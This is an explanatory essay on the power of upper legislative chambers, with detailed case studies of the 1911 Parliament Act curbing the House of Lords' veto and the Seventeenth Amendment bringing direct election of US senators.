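# How entrenched upper chambers lose power through curbs, reforms and changed selection

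## What makes an upper chamber strong or weak

Most countries have a parliament with a single house, but 79 had two in 2024, according to *Comparing Upper Chambers Across the World* (Svoren, 2025), a paper from the office that serves the non-party members of the British House of Lords. Political scientists call having two houses bicameralism. Voters normally elect the members of the lower house directly, and in parliamentary systems the government needs that house's support to stay in office. Members of the upper chamber, or second chamber, are chosen in many ways. Americans elect their senators, most members of the House of Lords are appointed, and German state governments send their own ministers to the Bundesrat.

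Since 1909, several upper chambers have lost most or all of their power to stop bills but have kept their names and seats and, in some cases, their place in the constitution. To understand how this happens, it helps to know what upper chambers are for, what powers they can have, and why two chambers with the same formal powers can behave very differently.

### What upper chambers are for

The original purpose of upper chambers was often to hold democracy back. Those based on a limited franchise acted as a conservative check on more popular lower houses, a role that became hard to defend under universal suffrage. Two other purposes have lasted better.

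One benefit of an upper chamber is that bills get a second round of detailed scrutiny, usually with more time and less partisan conflict. Svoren adds that ministers can promise to reconsider a clause in the upper chamber and avoid the embarrassment of backing down in the lower house.

An upper chamber can represent a territory or a group. The US Senate represents states. Bosnia and Herzegovina's House of Peoples has equal numbers of Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Local communities choose 22 of the 40 members of Slovenia's National Council, and employers, employees, farmers, universities and other interests choose the rest. *Bicameralism* (Bulmer 2017), a guide for people who write constitutions, gives these examples.

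*Bicameralism* (2019), by the economist Cecilia Testa, explains why it matters whom an upper chamber represents. If policies are points on a line and each legislator prefers some point, a single house that votes by majority will settle on the position of its middle member. Two houses that must agree will compromise between the positions of their middle members. If both houses represent the same voters, their middle members want the same policy and the second house changes nothing. If a minority dominates one house, policy moves some way towards that minority's position. How far it moves depends on the bargaining rules, especially which house makes the proposals.

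### The grades of power

Suppose a government introduces a bill to close its smallest rural hospitals. The 640-member lower house passes it by 340 votes to 300. The upper chamber has 100 members, many from rural districts, and rejects it by 60 to 40. What happens next depends on the country's override procedure, the steps, if any, by which one house can make law without the other's consent.

In Italy, Switzerland and the United States, the upper chamber has an absolute veto, meaning it can block a bill permanently. The two houses can still bargain, by sending amended texts back and forth or through a joint committee, but a bill becomes law only if both accept the same text. In *Elected Second Chambers and Their Powers* (2012), the political scientist Meg Russell surveyed the world's constitutions and found that 22 elected upper chambers, just under half of those surveyed, had this power over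 ordinary government bills. Sixteen of the 22 were in presidential systems, where a hostile legislature is less of a threat to the government's survival.

Other constitutions allow an override but set conditions on it. Japan's lower house needs a two-thirds majority, which here would be 427 votes, so the hospital bill fails there, as it does in Italy. Poland requires an absolute majority of the lower house's members, which would be 321, so the bill passes as soon as the lower house votes again. In India the government can call a joint sitting of both houses once the upper chamber has rejected a bill or gone six months without passing it. The hospital bill would win there by 380 to 360, but if the upper chamber had split 80 to 20 against, it would have lost by the same margin. Australia's procedure is the most demanding. The government must dissolve both houses and fight an election before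 it can hold a joint sitting, and by 2012 Australian governments had gone through such an election six times and reached the joint sitting once.

A suspensory veto only lets the upper chamber delay a bill for a fixed period, after which the other house can pass it alone. Ireland's Senate gets 90 days with the hospital bill, and during the 180 days after that the lower house can adopt it by a simple majority. In Britain the House of Commons has to pass the bill again in a new session, at least twelve months after its first main debate there. Russell points out that the resulting delay, usually described as about a year, varies a lot. If the bill reached the Lords late in a session, their rejection may delay it by only a few months. Even a short delay can hurt a government badly when an election is close.

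The weakest upper chambers can only give advice, as Botswana's House of Chiefs does, and the lower house can ignore their proposals. Bulmer notes that voters may start to ask why they are paying for such chambers.

One chamber can hold several of these powers at once. The Lords can delay most bills for about a year and bills purely about public money for only a month, but they have an absolute veto over bills that start in the Lords and any bill to prolong the life of a parliament. The German Bundesrat has an absolute veto over bills that concern the states' affairs, which make up roughly half of government bills, and the lower house can override it on the rest. A chamber's power over a bill therefore depends largely on the bill's category and on who decides that category.

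### Symmetry and incongruence

If the governing party had held 60 of the 100 upper seats, the hospital bill would probably have passed easily, regardless of the chamber's veto power. The best-known classification of upper chambers therefore considers membership as well as power. It comes from the chapter *Parliaments and Congresses* in Arend Lijphart's *Patterns of Democracy* (2012), a book that covers 36 democracies between 1945 and 2010.

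Lijphart judges the strength of an upper chamber on two dimensions, symmetry and incongruence. Symmetry covers how nearly equal the two houses' formal powers are and whether the upper chamber has the democratic standing to use its powers. Incongruence is how far the two houses differ in political composition, either because they have different electoral rules or because one of them over-represents some minority.

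A legislature whose two houses are symmetrical in power and incongruent in membership has strong bicameralism and scores 4.0. The United States is the standard case. Its houses have equal powers, and because every state has two senators, the best-represented tenth of the population had almost 40 per cent of the Senate's seats around 2000. Italy scores 3.0 because its houses have equal powers but voters fill them by similar methods. France also scores 3.0. Its National Assembly can override the Senate, but the Senate's membership is distinctive because small communes with less than a third of the population have more than half the votes in the body that elects it. Austria has weak bicameralism and scores 2.0, since the lower house can override the Bundesrat, whose seats roughly follow population. A legislature with one house scores 1.0.

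*The institutions of bicameralism* (Tsebelis and Money, 1997) summarises Lijphart's earlier scheme, from 1984, which counted a legislature as weak if it lacked either quality. That simpler usage is enough for most purposes. Countries also move on the later scale, as Belgium did when it dropped from 3.0 to 2.0 in 1995 because a reform severely reduced its Senate's power.

The placements are less certain than the decimal scores suggest. Lijphart puts Japan's upper house in the symmetrical group. Svoren reproduces a rival five-grade scale, by Patterson and Mughan, that classes it as "subordinate to the lower house", alongside the Lords. The two classifications differ over how much weight to give the lower house's power to override it with a two-thirds majority, which most governments lack. Russell's account supports Lijphart's placement, because Japanese governments have had to build oversized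 coalitions to get their bills through the upper house.

It is also somewhat uncertain how much incongruence matters by itself. Brown and Garlick (2023) studied more than 180,000 bills from 44 American states over ten years. The two houses of these state legislatures have equal powers, which helps isolate the effect of composition. If Lijphart's reasoning holds, the second house should pass fewer of the first house's bills as the ideological distance between them grows. Brown and Garlick found only modest evidence of this. The result may not apply to national parliaments, which can bring down a government, but it is a reason to treat incongruence as making conflict possible more than as predicting it.

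### Legitimacy as a third dimension

Canada's Senate is hard to place in a two-dimensional scheme. On paper it has an absolute veto over all legislation, but its members are appointed and use the veto sparingly. Lijphart classes the Senate as asymmetrical, which combines its legal powers and its reluctance to use them under a single label.

Russell argued in *Rethinking Bicameral Strength* (2013) for treating legitimacy as a dimension separate from formal powers. Legitimacy here means how widely people accept that a chamber may use the powers it has. Election is one of several sources of legitimacy. The Bundesrat, for example, draws its legitimacy from the state governments that sit in it. Russell (2010), in *A Stronger Second Chamber*, found that the Lords was more assertive after most hereditary members left in 1999, although its formal powers stayed the same.

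An upper chamber with little legitimacy can face criticism whether or not it uses its powers. Provincial parliaments elect the Dutch upper house, which has an absolute veto. Critics call it undemocratic when it uses the veto and redundant when it does not.

*A new index of bicameralism* (Mueller, Vatter and Dick, 2021) scores upper chambers in 14 countries, giving up to one point on each of three criteria. The first is selection, where a chamber scores if voters elect it directly or if regional governments sit in it. The second is deliberation, meaning the quality of debate. The third is satisfaction with what the chamber does, where it scores if nobody has seriously tried to abolish or overhaul it in recent decades.

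| Upper chamber of | Selection | Deliberation | No major reform attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Germany | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ireland | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Czech Republic | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Austria, Belgium, Canada, Netherlands, Spain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

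They then add the total to Lijphart's score, with small corrections, to get an overall measure of strength. Switzerland scores highest with 7, Austria and Belgium score lowest with 2, and Britain and Canada both score 3. They considered multiplying instead, on the theory that a chamber with no legitimacy has no usable power. They report that the two methods give almost identical results across the whole set, but multiplying would give Canada a score of zero. Adding seems the better choice, because a chamber that lacks legitimacy but has a veto can still use it.

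Across 29 rich democracies, including 15 with a single house, each extra point on the index was associated with lower government spending (by about 1.5 percentage points of GDP) and more regional autonomy. Mueller and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

The reform column is the least reliable part of the index. It counts a lack of reform attempts as a sign that people are content with the chamber, but they may also leave it alone because changing it looks hopeless. Mueller and colleagues themselves say that reform of the Australian Senate failed only because the hurdles to constitutional amendment are so high. Where the hurdles are even higher, reformers may never try, and the chamber then gets a legitimacy point because it is hard to change. The column can also understate a chamber's legitimacy, since a chamber that uses its powers gives governments a reason to attack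 it.

The grades behind the deliberation column come from one expert, André Bächtiger, a specialist in parliamentary debate. He graded all 14 chambers from 0 to 4, and a grade of 2 or more earned the point. The US Senate got a 1, with a note that it would have merited a 2 before party polarisation set in during the 1990s. A 2 would have tied the United States with Switzerland at the top.

Measuring different features gives a very different ranking. Mueller and colleagues describe an earlier measure by Vercesi (2017), covering ten EU countries, that was based on how members get their seats and whom they are supposed to represent. Spain's Senate came joint first and the Lords came last, whereas in the 2021 index Spain scores 0 and Britain scores 1. A survey across many countries would be the obvious way to settle which ranking is better, but Mueller and colleagues knew of none. The scattered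 national polls fit their scores reasonably well. In France, which scores 1, 61 per cent of respondents in 2008 thought the Senate important. In Austria, which scores 0, 91 per cent said in 2005 that they did not know what the Bundesrat was for.

### What a constitution can protect

A constitution can protect an upper chamber from a hostile majority through entrenchment, which makes a law harder to change than ordinary law. In Japan, a constitutional amendment needs a two-thirds majority in each house, so the upper house must agree to any amendment that would weaken it. Britain has no such rule, and Parliament changes the constitution by ordinary legislation. Some constitutions also entrench the protective rule itself (double entrenchment), so that a simple majority cannot repeal the rule and then weaken the chamber.

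An upper chamber's strength depends largely on whether the entrenched rule guarantees seats, which fixes who is represented and in what share, or powers, which fixes what the chamber can decide or block. A guarantee of seats does not bring a guarantee of powers, though people often speak as if it did. Around 2000, the best-represented tenth of Spain's population had nearly 24 per cent of the seats in the Senate, yet the lower house can override the Senate by a simple majority after two months. The Dutch upper house favours no region but has an absolute veto.

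Minority representation in a single house can also come with or without a veto. New Zealand reserves seats in its one-house parliament for voters on a separate Māori roll, which gives them members but no veto. Article 81 of Kosovo's constitution gives minority groups a veto through special majority rules.

Reserving seats for a group can also give it less representation than it seems to if other people choose who fills them. Serving politicians elect most members of the Irish Senate from five panels, for fields such as agriculture, labour and culture, and they tend to choose other politicians. Lijphart quotes the political scientist Chubb, who found that many of the senators had "only tenuous connections with the interests they affect to represent".

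## The House of Lords loses its veto, 1909 to 1914

At the start of 1909 the House of Lords had an absolute veto over every bill. According to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*, the only restraint was a convention that the Lords would not change or block bills about tax and spending. Most members had inherited their seats, and a large majority were Unionists, the name Conservatives and their allies then used because they wanted to keep Ireland fully united with Britain.

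The Liberals won 401 seats to the Unionists' 157 in the 1906 House of Commons election, but their bills still needed the Lords' consent. The peers were fairly careful about which bills they blocked. They passed the Trade Disputes Act of 1906, which had strong working-class support, and old age pensions in 1908, although many of them thought pensions dangerously socialist. They wrecked the Education Bill of 1906, which mattered most to Protestants outside the Church of England, and threw out a bill to reduce the number of pubs. Murray (2009), in *The ‘People’s Budget’ A Century On*, notes that none of the lost bills was popular enough for the government to fight an election over. In 1907 the Commons passed a resolution in favour of limiting the veto, but nothing came of it. David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), told his colleagues that they were "beginning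 to look silly".

### The budget and the two elections

Lloyd George needed to cover a deficit of about £16 million in 1909, mainly because of the new pensions and battleships. His budget raised income tax on the better off, added a supertax on incomes above £5,000, took 20 per cent of future rises in land values and sharply raised the duties on pubs. Two of these measures partly achieved what the Lords had blocked in earlier bills. The land tax required a valuation of all land, which the peers had resisted for Scotland, and the duties would close some pubs. Murray finds little support for the view that Lloyd George designed the budget as a trap for the Lords. Lloyd George's notes suggest that he wanted to get round the veto and assumed that the peers would not interfere with a finance bill.

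On 30 November 1909, the Lords voted by 350 to 75 to withhold consent from the budget until the country had judged it. Lord Lansdowne, the Unionist leader in the Lords, proposed the motion, according to Hansard (1909), the official record of parliamentary debates. Lord Crewe, for the Liberals, warned that the government would now seek "guarantees, fenced about and guarded by the force of statute", as The Spectator (1909) reported.

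The dispute was over whether the Lords could still use their undoubted legal power to reject a budget. In a speech in *Proceedings in Parliament (1909-32)*, a minister gave the government's argument that, under an unwritten constitution, some legal powers fall out of use until they are dead for practical purposes. His example was the Crown's power to refuse assent to a bill that both houses had passed.

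The Unionist leaders did not expect to win the election they were forcing. According to Murray's evidence, Arthur Balfour, the party leader, and his agents expected a narrow defeat that would leave the Liberals dependent on the votes of Irish Nationalist MPs. The Liberals would then need another election to deal with the Lords, and the Unionists hoped to win that one. Lord St Aldwyn, a senior Unionist, told Balfour it was "the worst gamble" he had ever known in politics.

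In the January 1910 election, the Liberals won 275 seats, the Unionists 273, the Irish Nationalists 82 and Labour 40, which left the Liberals and Labour together 21 seats short of a majority. The Irish Nationalists wanted Home Rule, meaning an Irish parliament for domestic affairs, and they wanted to end the Lords' veto because the Lords had killed a Home Rule bill in 1893. The cabinet was split over whether to change the membership of the Lords or cut their powers. It chose to cut their powers because both the Irish Nationalists and its own Radicals pressed for it.

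On 14 April 1910 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, introduced the Parliament Bill, and Irish MPs agreed to support the budget even though they disliked its whiskey duties. The Lords passed the budget in a single sitting two weeks later. That ended the original quarrel over the budget, but the government was still committed to removing the veto.

Asquith had also promised not to call another election unless he could be sure that the voters' verdict would become law, so he needed the King's help in advance. Edward VII died in May, and the party leaders negotiated in private for most of the next six months without reaching a deal. On 15 November the cabinet told the new king, George V, that it could not advise an election unless he would be ready to create new peers if the government won an adequate majority. He agreed, but this stayed secret until the following summer, when Asquith read out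 the cabinet's statement in a debate recorded in Hansard. The December election left the parties almost exactly where they had been.

### Why the peers gave way

The Commons approved the Parliament Bill in principle on 2 March 1911 by 368 votes to 243, according to the Journal of Liberal History's *The Parliament Bill passes its second reading in the House of Commons*. The Lords let the bill through the same stage, then rewrote it. Lansdowne's main amendment would have required a referendum on Home Rule and certain other major bills before they could become law. The government refused, and in July Asquith told Lansdowne and Balfour what the King had agreed to do.

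No law limited how many peers the King could create on his ministers' advice. Only one government had used this power to gain a majority, with twelve new peers in 1711, though the threat alone had helped to pass the Reform Bill in 1832. Asquith had a list of 249 Liberals suitable for peerages. Lexden, in *The bishops and the rats*, adds that Crewe talked of 300 to 400 and that officials had planned to introduce six new peers an hour.

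Some peers still thought ministers were bluffing. On 10 August 1911, the last day of debate, Lord Morley read out a statement for the government. He said that if the bill fell, the King would create enough peers "to guard against any possible combination" of its opponents (Hansard, 1911). He added that every vote against the government's motion was a vote for a large and prompt creation of peers.

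By then almost all the Unionist peers agreed that the bill was terrible, but they disagreed about what to do. Newspapers called those who would yield "Hedgers" and those who would fight to the last ditch "Ditchers".

Lord Rosebery, a former Liberal prime minister, gave the main argument for yielding, which was that the bill would become law within months whatever the Lords did that night, and they could only choose whether it came with hundreds of new Liberal peers. Lord Midleton, a Unionist, warned that a Liberal majority in the Lords could pass Home Rule the following year, whereas under the bill alone the Unionists would have two years to turn the country against it. Another Unionist, speaking for Ireland, noted that a Liberal majority would also stop any later attempt to repeal the Act or reform the House on Unionist terms. Rosebery also said that in his 43 years as a peer he had never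 believed a hereditary house could resist a measure backed by two elections.

The Ditchers, led by former Lord Chancellor Lord Halsbury, thought that giving in to the threat to create new peers would teach ministers to use it again. The Duke of Northumberland said that a House which yielded would either become the slave of the Commons or face the same creation of peers later, and he did not care whether they came in 1911 or 1913. One speaker predicted a second threat as soon as Home Rule reached the Lords. He thought it better to make the government carry out the first, because public disgust would stop any later ministry from trying it. Northumberland also saw little value in the two-year delay, which he counted as eighteen months of liberty followed by none. He hoped that a House swamped with new peers would force the country to build a stronger one.

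Lord Salisbury had suggested a third approach, in which a future Unionist government could restore the balance by creating 200 or 300 peers of its own. Midleton replied that the party could hardly call the practice an outrage and then copy it.

Home Rule came before the Lords twice in 1913, and the government did not ask the King to create peers. It used the slower procedure in the new Act instead. The Ditchers could fairly answer that the government had less need of a threat once the veto was gone, but the Hedgers had better predicted whether it would repeat the threat, which was the point that divided the two groups that night.

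Lansdowne advised his followers to abstain, and Midleton estimated that about 400 peers would do so. But Halsbury's group might then outvote the small Liberal contingent. To prevent this, Lord Camperdown announced that he would vote for the bill, though he said he hated it. The Duke of Norfolk had meant to abstain, but now said he would vote against it because he could not bear Unionists helping to pass it.

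The Lords passed the bill by 131 votes to 114. Lexden divides the majority into 81 Liberals, 37 Unionists and 13 bishops. If the 37 Unionists had abstained with their colleagues, the government would have lost by 20. If only the bishops had abstained, it would still have won by four. The Ashburton Guardian's *The Bill Passed* (1911) reported that thirty of the Unionists joined the government side at the last moment, when they saw the danger. George V wrote in his diary that the result spared him "any further humiliation by a creation of peers" (quoted in Hardie, *The King and the Constitutional Crisis of 1911*).

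### What the Parliament Act changed

The *Parliament Act 1911* created one procedure for money bills and another for almost all other bills. Section 1 defines a money bill as a public bill that contains "only" provisions on national but not local taxes, government spending, public accounts, government loans and minor matters connected with them. If the Commons sends the Lords a money bill at least a month before the end of the session (the working period of Parliament, usually about a year) and the Lords do not pass it unamended within a month, it goes to the monarch and becomes law without the Lords' consent.

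The Parliament Act's definition of a money bill is narrow because the bill must deal only with financial matters such as taxation and spending. The Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024) explains that the annual finance bill often falls outside the definition because it also covers matters such as tax administration. The 1909 budget, which led to the Act, might well have fallen outside it too, because it ordered a valuation of all the land in the kingdom. In that case, the Lords could still have delayed the budget for two years under the Act.

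Other public bills needed more patience. The Act's original text, in a collection of documents under the heading *George V*, set these conditions:

1. The Commons had to pass the bill in three successive sessions, and an election in between made no difference.
2. The Lords had to receive it at least a month before the end of each session and reject it each time. Failing to pass it counted as rejection, and so did insisting on amendments that the Commons refused.
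3. Two years had to go by between the bill's second reading in the Commons in the first session, which is the vote on its principle, and the day the Commons passed it in the third.
4. The text had to stay the same, apart from changes that the passage of time made necessary and amendments that the Lords had made.

The Commons could also suggest other amendments for the Lords to consider without putting them into the bill, so offering a compromise did not restart the required waiting period.

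The Speaker, who chairs the Commons, decides whether a bill meets these tests. The Speaker certifies that a bill is a money bill, or that the Commons has followed the three-session procedure, and no court may question the certificate. The Commons therefore controls how bills are classified, and the Lords have no appeal.

The Lords still have an absolute veto over bills that start in their own house, private bills (which apply to particular people or organisations) and bills to prolong a Parliament, because the Parliament Act left those bills out. Without the exception for prolonging a Parliament, a Commons majority could have put off elections indefinitely. That exception came from the Lords. The Liberals had voted against it in the Commons, and Hansard shows that one Liberal MP, Sir Henry Dalziel, protested when ministers accepted it in August 1911. The exceptions did not include the Parliament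 Act itself, so a later government could use the Act in 1949 to shorten the delay the Lords could impose.

The Act also cut the maximum length of a Parliament from seven years to five, which made the power to delay bills more valuable to the Lords. A government needed over two years to force a bill through, so it had to start in the first half of its term or hope to win the next election. Near the end of a term, delay could be as effective as a veto.

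None of this changed the membership of the House of Lords. The preamble stated an intention to replace the House with a chamber "constituted on a popular instead of hereditary basis", but added that this could not happen immediately. UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911* attributes the lack of follow-up over the next few years to the pressure of other business and then the First World War.

### Home Rule and the two-year delay

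Two Acts passed in 1914 without the Lords' consent. The Welsh Church Act ended the Church of England's official status in Wales, and the Government of Ireland Act provided for Home Rule. Asquith had introduced the Irish bill in April 1912.

| Session | Commons second reading | Commons passes the bill | Lords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912–13 | 9 May 1912 | 16 January 1913 | Reject it on 30 January 1913, by 326 to 69 |
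| 1913 | 10 June 1913 | 7 July 1913 | Reject it on 15 July 1913, by 302 to 64 |
| 1914 | 6 April 1914 | 25 May 1914 | Have not passed it when the session ends |

The two-year period began on 9 May 1912, so the Commons could not usefully pass the bill for the third time before 9 May 1914. It did so on 25 May. The bill became law on 18 September 1914, the last day of the session.

The Lords delayed the bill by about twenty months, close to the eighteen that Northumberland had scorned. The eight months the Commons took over it in the first session were not the Lords' doing. If the Lords had accepted it at the end of January 1913, or if 400 new Liberal peers had been there to do so, it would have become law early that year.

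Those eighteen months changed a great deal, but not as Midleton had hoped. No election took place, so voters had no chance to give a verdict on Home Rule. Instead, Unionists in Ulster, the mostly Protestant north of Ireland, organised a private army to resist the law. The Centenaries Timeline lists what followed: a ban on importing arms, a proposal by Lloyd George to let individual counties stay out, a failed conference at Buckingham Palace, and nationalist volunteers landing rifles near Dublin. Lord Templetown had polled 121 Unionist clubs before the vote of August 1911 and found all of them for resistance. He had correctly warned that the bill would drive Ulster to the edge of civil war, but he was wrong to call the eighteen months worthless.

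By 1914 ministers were ready to make concessions on Ulster, but the Government of Ireland Bill had to keep its wording of January 1913. They tried to put the concessions into a separate amending bill, which the Lords rewrote to exclude the whole of Ulster. War broke out in August, and Parliament suspended the Government of Ireland Act on the day it became law. It never took effect, and a different Act replaced it in 1920.

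So the delay helped to defeat Home Rule in the form that the Commons had passed three times. The Lords were only partly responsible, because they could not have known that a European war would break out, and the resistance that mattered most was in Ulster, not Westminster. A delaying power allows time for other things to happen, and it is most useful to a chamber whose allies outside are willing to act. The Lords had no such allies over the Welsh Church, where their power delayed disestablishment by two years and the war delayed it by a few more.

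The Lords also held up a temperance bill for Scotland but agreed to it in the second session, according to UK Parliament's *The Parliament Acts*, so the government never had to finish the Parliament Act procedure.

### Was the membership to blame?

There is good evidence that the Lords lost their veto partly because they were hereditary, but their political one-sidedness probably mattered more. Governments changed while the Unionist majority in the Lords remained, so only Liberal governments lost their bills. Rosebery told the peers that heredity was a problem, and the Unionist leaders half conceded it in 1911, when Lansdowne proposed a new house of 350. Hereditary peers would choose only 100 members from among themselves, MPs would choose another 120, and the government would appoint 100 in proportion to party strength in the Commons.

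But the membership cannot explain why the crisis came in 1909, because it had been much the same in 1893 and 1906, when the Lords rejected or wrecked major Liberal bills and kept their veto. Northumberland told the House that the Lords had done nothing new since 1905 except reject a money bill, and he seems right on that point. John Bercow, then Speaker of the Commons, argued in a lecture that the contest began with the 1906 election and lasted five years, not two. The resolution of 1907 supports him as far as Liberal intentions go. Before 1909, however, the Liberals lacked an issue on which voters would back them against the peers. The peers gave them one by rejecting taxes on land, which many of them owned.

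The balance of parties then determined what kind of change followed. After the Lords accepted the budget in April 1910, a Liberal government with its own majority could have stopped there or reformed the chamber's membership, as part of the cabinet wanted. But Asquith had no such majority, and the Irish Nationalists had little use for a better-chosen upper chamber that might still reject Home Rule. Liberal Radicals also wanted to limit the veto rather than reform the membership, but without the Nationalists' 82 seats the government would probably not have held to the Parliament Bill through a second election.

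Asquith's argument in March 1911 suggests that the membership of the Lords was a real complaint, even though the government left it alone. He accused the Unionists of wanting to reform the Lords in order to strengthen them against the Commons. A chamber that people accepted more readily would have been harder to override, so a government that wanted the Commons to prevail had a reason to keep the hereditary peers, despite the preamble's promise.

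The size of the House also mattered, because ministers could change its balance by adding peers whenever the King agreed. Balfour pointed out in the censure debate that the United States, Australia and South Africa gave their governments no power to flood the upper chamber, and he wanted Britain to treat the practice as equally unthinkable. Other governments did later pack their upper chambers, but in 1911 ministers got the Parliament Bill passed without having to use the power. If the number of seats had been fixed, the peers who rejected the budget by 350 to 75 could have rejected the Parliament Bill as often as the Commons passed it.

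## American senators pass from state legislatures to voters, 1890s to 1913

During the fight over the Parliament Act, Americans changed who chose their senators. The Parliament Act cut the powers of the Lords but left the members in place, whereas the Seventeenth Amendment to the US Constitution left the Senate's powers alone and moved the choice of senators from state legislatures to voters. Schleicher and Zywicki, law professors on opposite sides of the argument over repeal, agree in *The Seventeenth Amendment* that no other amendment since 1791 has substantially altered the structure of Congress.

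The case shows that a chamber and the body it represents can lose power separately. Since 1913 state legislatures have had almost no say in who sits in the Senate, but Congress still cannot pass a bill without the Senate's agreement.

### How legislatures chose senators

The original Constitution gave every state two senators, elected by its legislature for six years. George Mason of Virginia argued that the states needed a way to defend themselves against the federal government. Roger Sherman of Connecticut wrote in 1789 that senators who depended on the legislatures for re-election would be "vigilant in supporting their rights". The law professor Michael Dimino, who quotes both men in his Heritage Foundation essay *The Popular Election of Senators Amendment*, writes that the founders also wanted to shield one house from popular opinion.

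State legislatures elected senators in their own ways until 1866, when Congress imposed a standard procedure. Each house voted separately on a fixed day, and a candidate with a majority in both won the seat. Otherwise the two houses met together and voted at least once a day until someone had a majority or the session ended.

Suppose Democrats hold 55 of the 100 seats in a state's lower house and Republicans hold 18 of the 30 in its upper house. The houses disagree on a senator, so they meet together, and the Democrats have 67 votes out of 130, one more than they need. If two Democrats hold out for a rival, nobody has a majority. The procedure did not eliminate the weakest candidate, so members could repeat the same vote every day until they went home and left the Senate seat empty.

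*The 100th Anniversary of the 17th Amendment* (Schiller and Stewart 2013) uses the journals of state legislatures to examine 752 Senate elections between 1871 and 1913, with 577,042 individual votes. Nearly 30 per cent of the elections went to a joint session, and one took 209 ballots there (Schiller and Stewart 2020). But 98 per cent of winners came from the party that controlled the legislature, so most of the long contests must have been about which member of the majority party would get the seat.

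Historians count the legislative deadlocks over choosing senators differently. *Amending the Constitution* (2013), a short official history, gives 45 deadlocks in 20 states between 1891 and 1905. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Seventeenth Amendment* (2006) gives 71 between 1885 and 1912, 17 of which left a seat empty for a whole legislative session or longer. Delaware had no senators at all from 1901 to 1903. Governors sometimes tried to fill such vacancies, but the Constitution let them appoint senators only while the legislature was in recess, and the Senate often refused to seat these appointees, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Vacancies Amendment*.

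Long contests gave rich candidates an opportunity to buy votes. In Montana in 1899, two mine owners, William Clark and W. G. Conrad, reportedly spent more than $1 million between them. The legislature voted on the Senate seat at noon and held hearings about bribery in the early afternoon. Clark admitted to a "personal disbursement" of over $140,000 to legislators. A Senate committee unanimously concluded that bribes had bought more than half of his majority, and he resigned while the Senate was debating its report. William Lorimer of Illinois won his seat in 1909 after a long deadlock. A year later the *Chicago Tribune* reported that four legislators had taken bribes to vote for him, and the Senate removed him in 1912.

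It is uncertain how common bribery was in Senate elections. The political scientist Ralph Rossum, writing for the Center for the Study of Federalism, counts only seven proven cases of corruption among the 1,180 senators elected from 1789 to 1909, while Schiller and Stewart say legislators were often bribed. Seven is surely too low, because successful bribery usually leaves no record, but Schiller and Stewart's examples come from notorious contests and do not establish a rate. Publicity about bribery mattered more to reformers than how often it happened.

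The Senate remained powerful despite the scandals and its poor reputation. In *The Election of Senators*, Haynes (1906) wrote that the chamber had never before been "at once so berated and so extolled". Newspapers accused it of taking over appointments and treaties from the president and control of spending from the House of Representatives.

### The states change the practice first

An amendment that starts in Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, so the Senate could block any change to the way its members were chosen. The House of Representatives first passed an amendment for direct election in January 1893 and passed similar ones in four of the next five Congresses. None of them passed the Senate.

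The states could give voters a say in choosing senators without an amendment, because the Constitution did not specify how legislators should decide whom to elect. Many states began to hold party primaries for the Senate. The results were not binding, but the majority party in the legislature usually elected the winner of its own primary.

Oregon went further. Under a law of 1901, officials sent the popular vote for senator to the legislature, which announced the winner. Reformers hoped this would deter legislators from electing anybody else. The state later asked candidates for the legislature to pledge, during their own campaigns, to vote for the winner of the popular vote for senator, regardless of party. By 1907 the system worked. Legislators still cast the formal votes, but those who had taken the pledge had given up their freedom to choose the senator.

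By 1912 a majority of states had adopted something like direct election, though the number depends on the definition. Scholars who count primary laws that worked as direct elections find 29 or 30 states. York's *Would Repealing the 17th Amendment Revive Federalism?* (2018) finds that 28 had a popular general election of some kind by the time the amendment took effect and that all but two had some form of primary. Far fewer states had directly elected senators. A 2012 draft of Carson, Madonna and colleagues' *Building a Record* lists three states with such senators at the start of the Congress of 1911–13, and nine more that elected theirs directly in 1912.

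Schleicher (2014), in *The Seventeenth Amendment and Federalism in an Age of National Political Parties*, argues that state politicians willingly gave up the valuable power to choose senators because it had become a burden to them. Once the parties were national and had clear ideologies, people voted for a state legislator in order to get a senator. In 1858, for example, Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas debated slavery in the western territories before an Illinois legislative election in which neither man was on the ballot. A legislator could do good work on roads and schools and still lose because voters disliked the party's choice for the Senate. Direct election let people vote for senators and state legislators separately.

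### How the Senate came to agree

Article V of the Constitution lets a convention, as well as Congress, propose amendments. If two-thirds of the state legislatures apply for a convention, Congress must call one, and the Senate cannot refuse. The states had never used this method. In 1893 Nebraska applied for a convention on the election of senators, and in 1899 Pennsylvania sent every other state a model application that called for a convention, where earlier petitions had asked Congress to propose an amendment. More than 25 states applied over the next decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Article V Convention for Proposing Constitutional Amendments* (2012). Two-thirds meant 31 states when there were 46, and 32 after Arizona and New Mexico joined in 1912.

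The Congressional Research Service considers this the most successful example of the "prodding effect." Senators had reason to prefer an amendment they could draft to one a convention might write. As other states copied the Oregon system, more senators also owed their seats to a popular vote and had nothing to fear from an amendment requiring one.

Later convention campaigns suggest that the second cause was important. Two came at least as close to the required number of state applications as the campaign for direct election had, but neither had first changed how members of Congress won their seats, and Congress proposed neither amendment. In the 1960s, 33 states applied for a convention on how to draw state legislative districts, one short of the number needed. A campaign for a balanced federal budget reached 32 applications in 1983, two short. The Senate had passed a balanced budget amendment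 by 69 to 31 the year before, but the House had fallen short of two-thirds.

The House passed the resolution again in 1911, by 296 votes to 16. It would also have ended Congress's power to regulate Senate elections, leaving Southern states free to keep Black citizens from voting. Supporters of this "race rider" said it protected state sovereignty. Senator Joseph Bristow of Kansas proposed a substitute without it. The Senate split 44 to 44 on 12 June 1911, and the vice president, James Sherman, broke the tie in Bristow's favour. The Senate then passed the resolution by 64 to 24, five votes more than it needed. The House held out for almost a year before accepting the Senate's version in May 1912.

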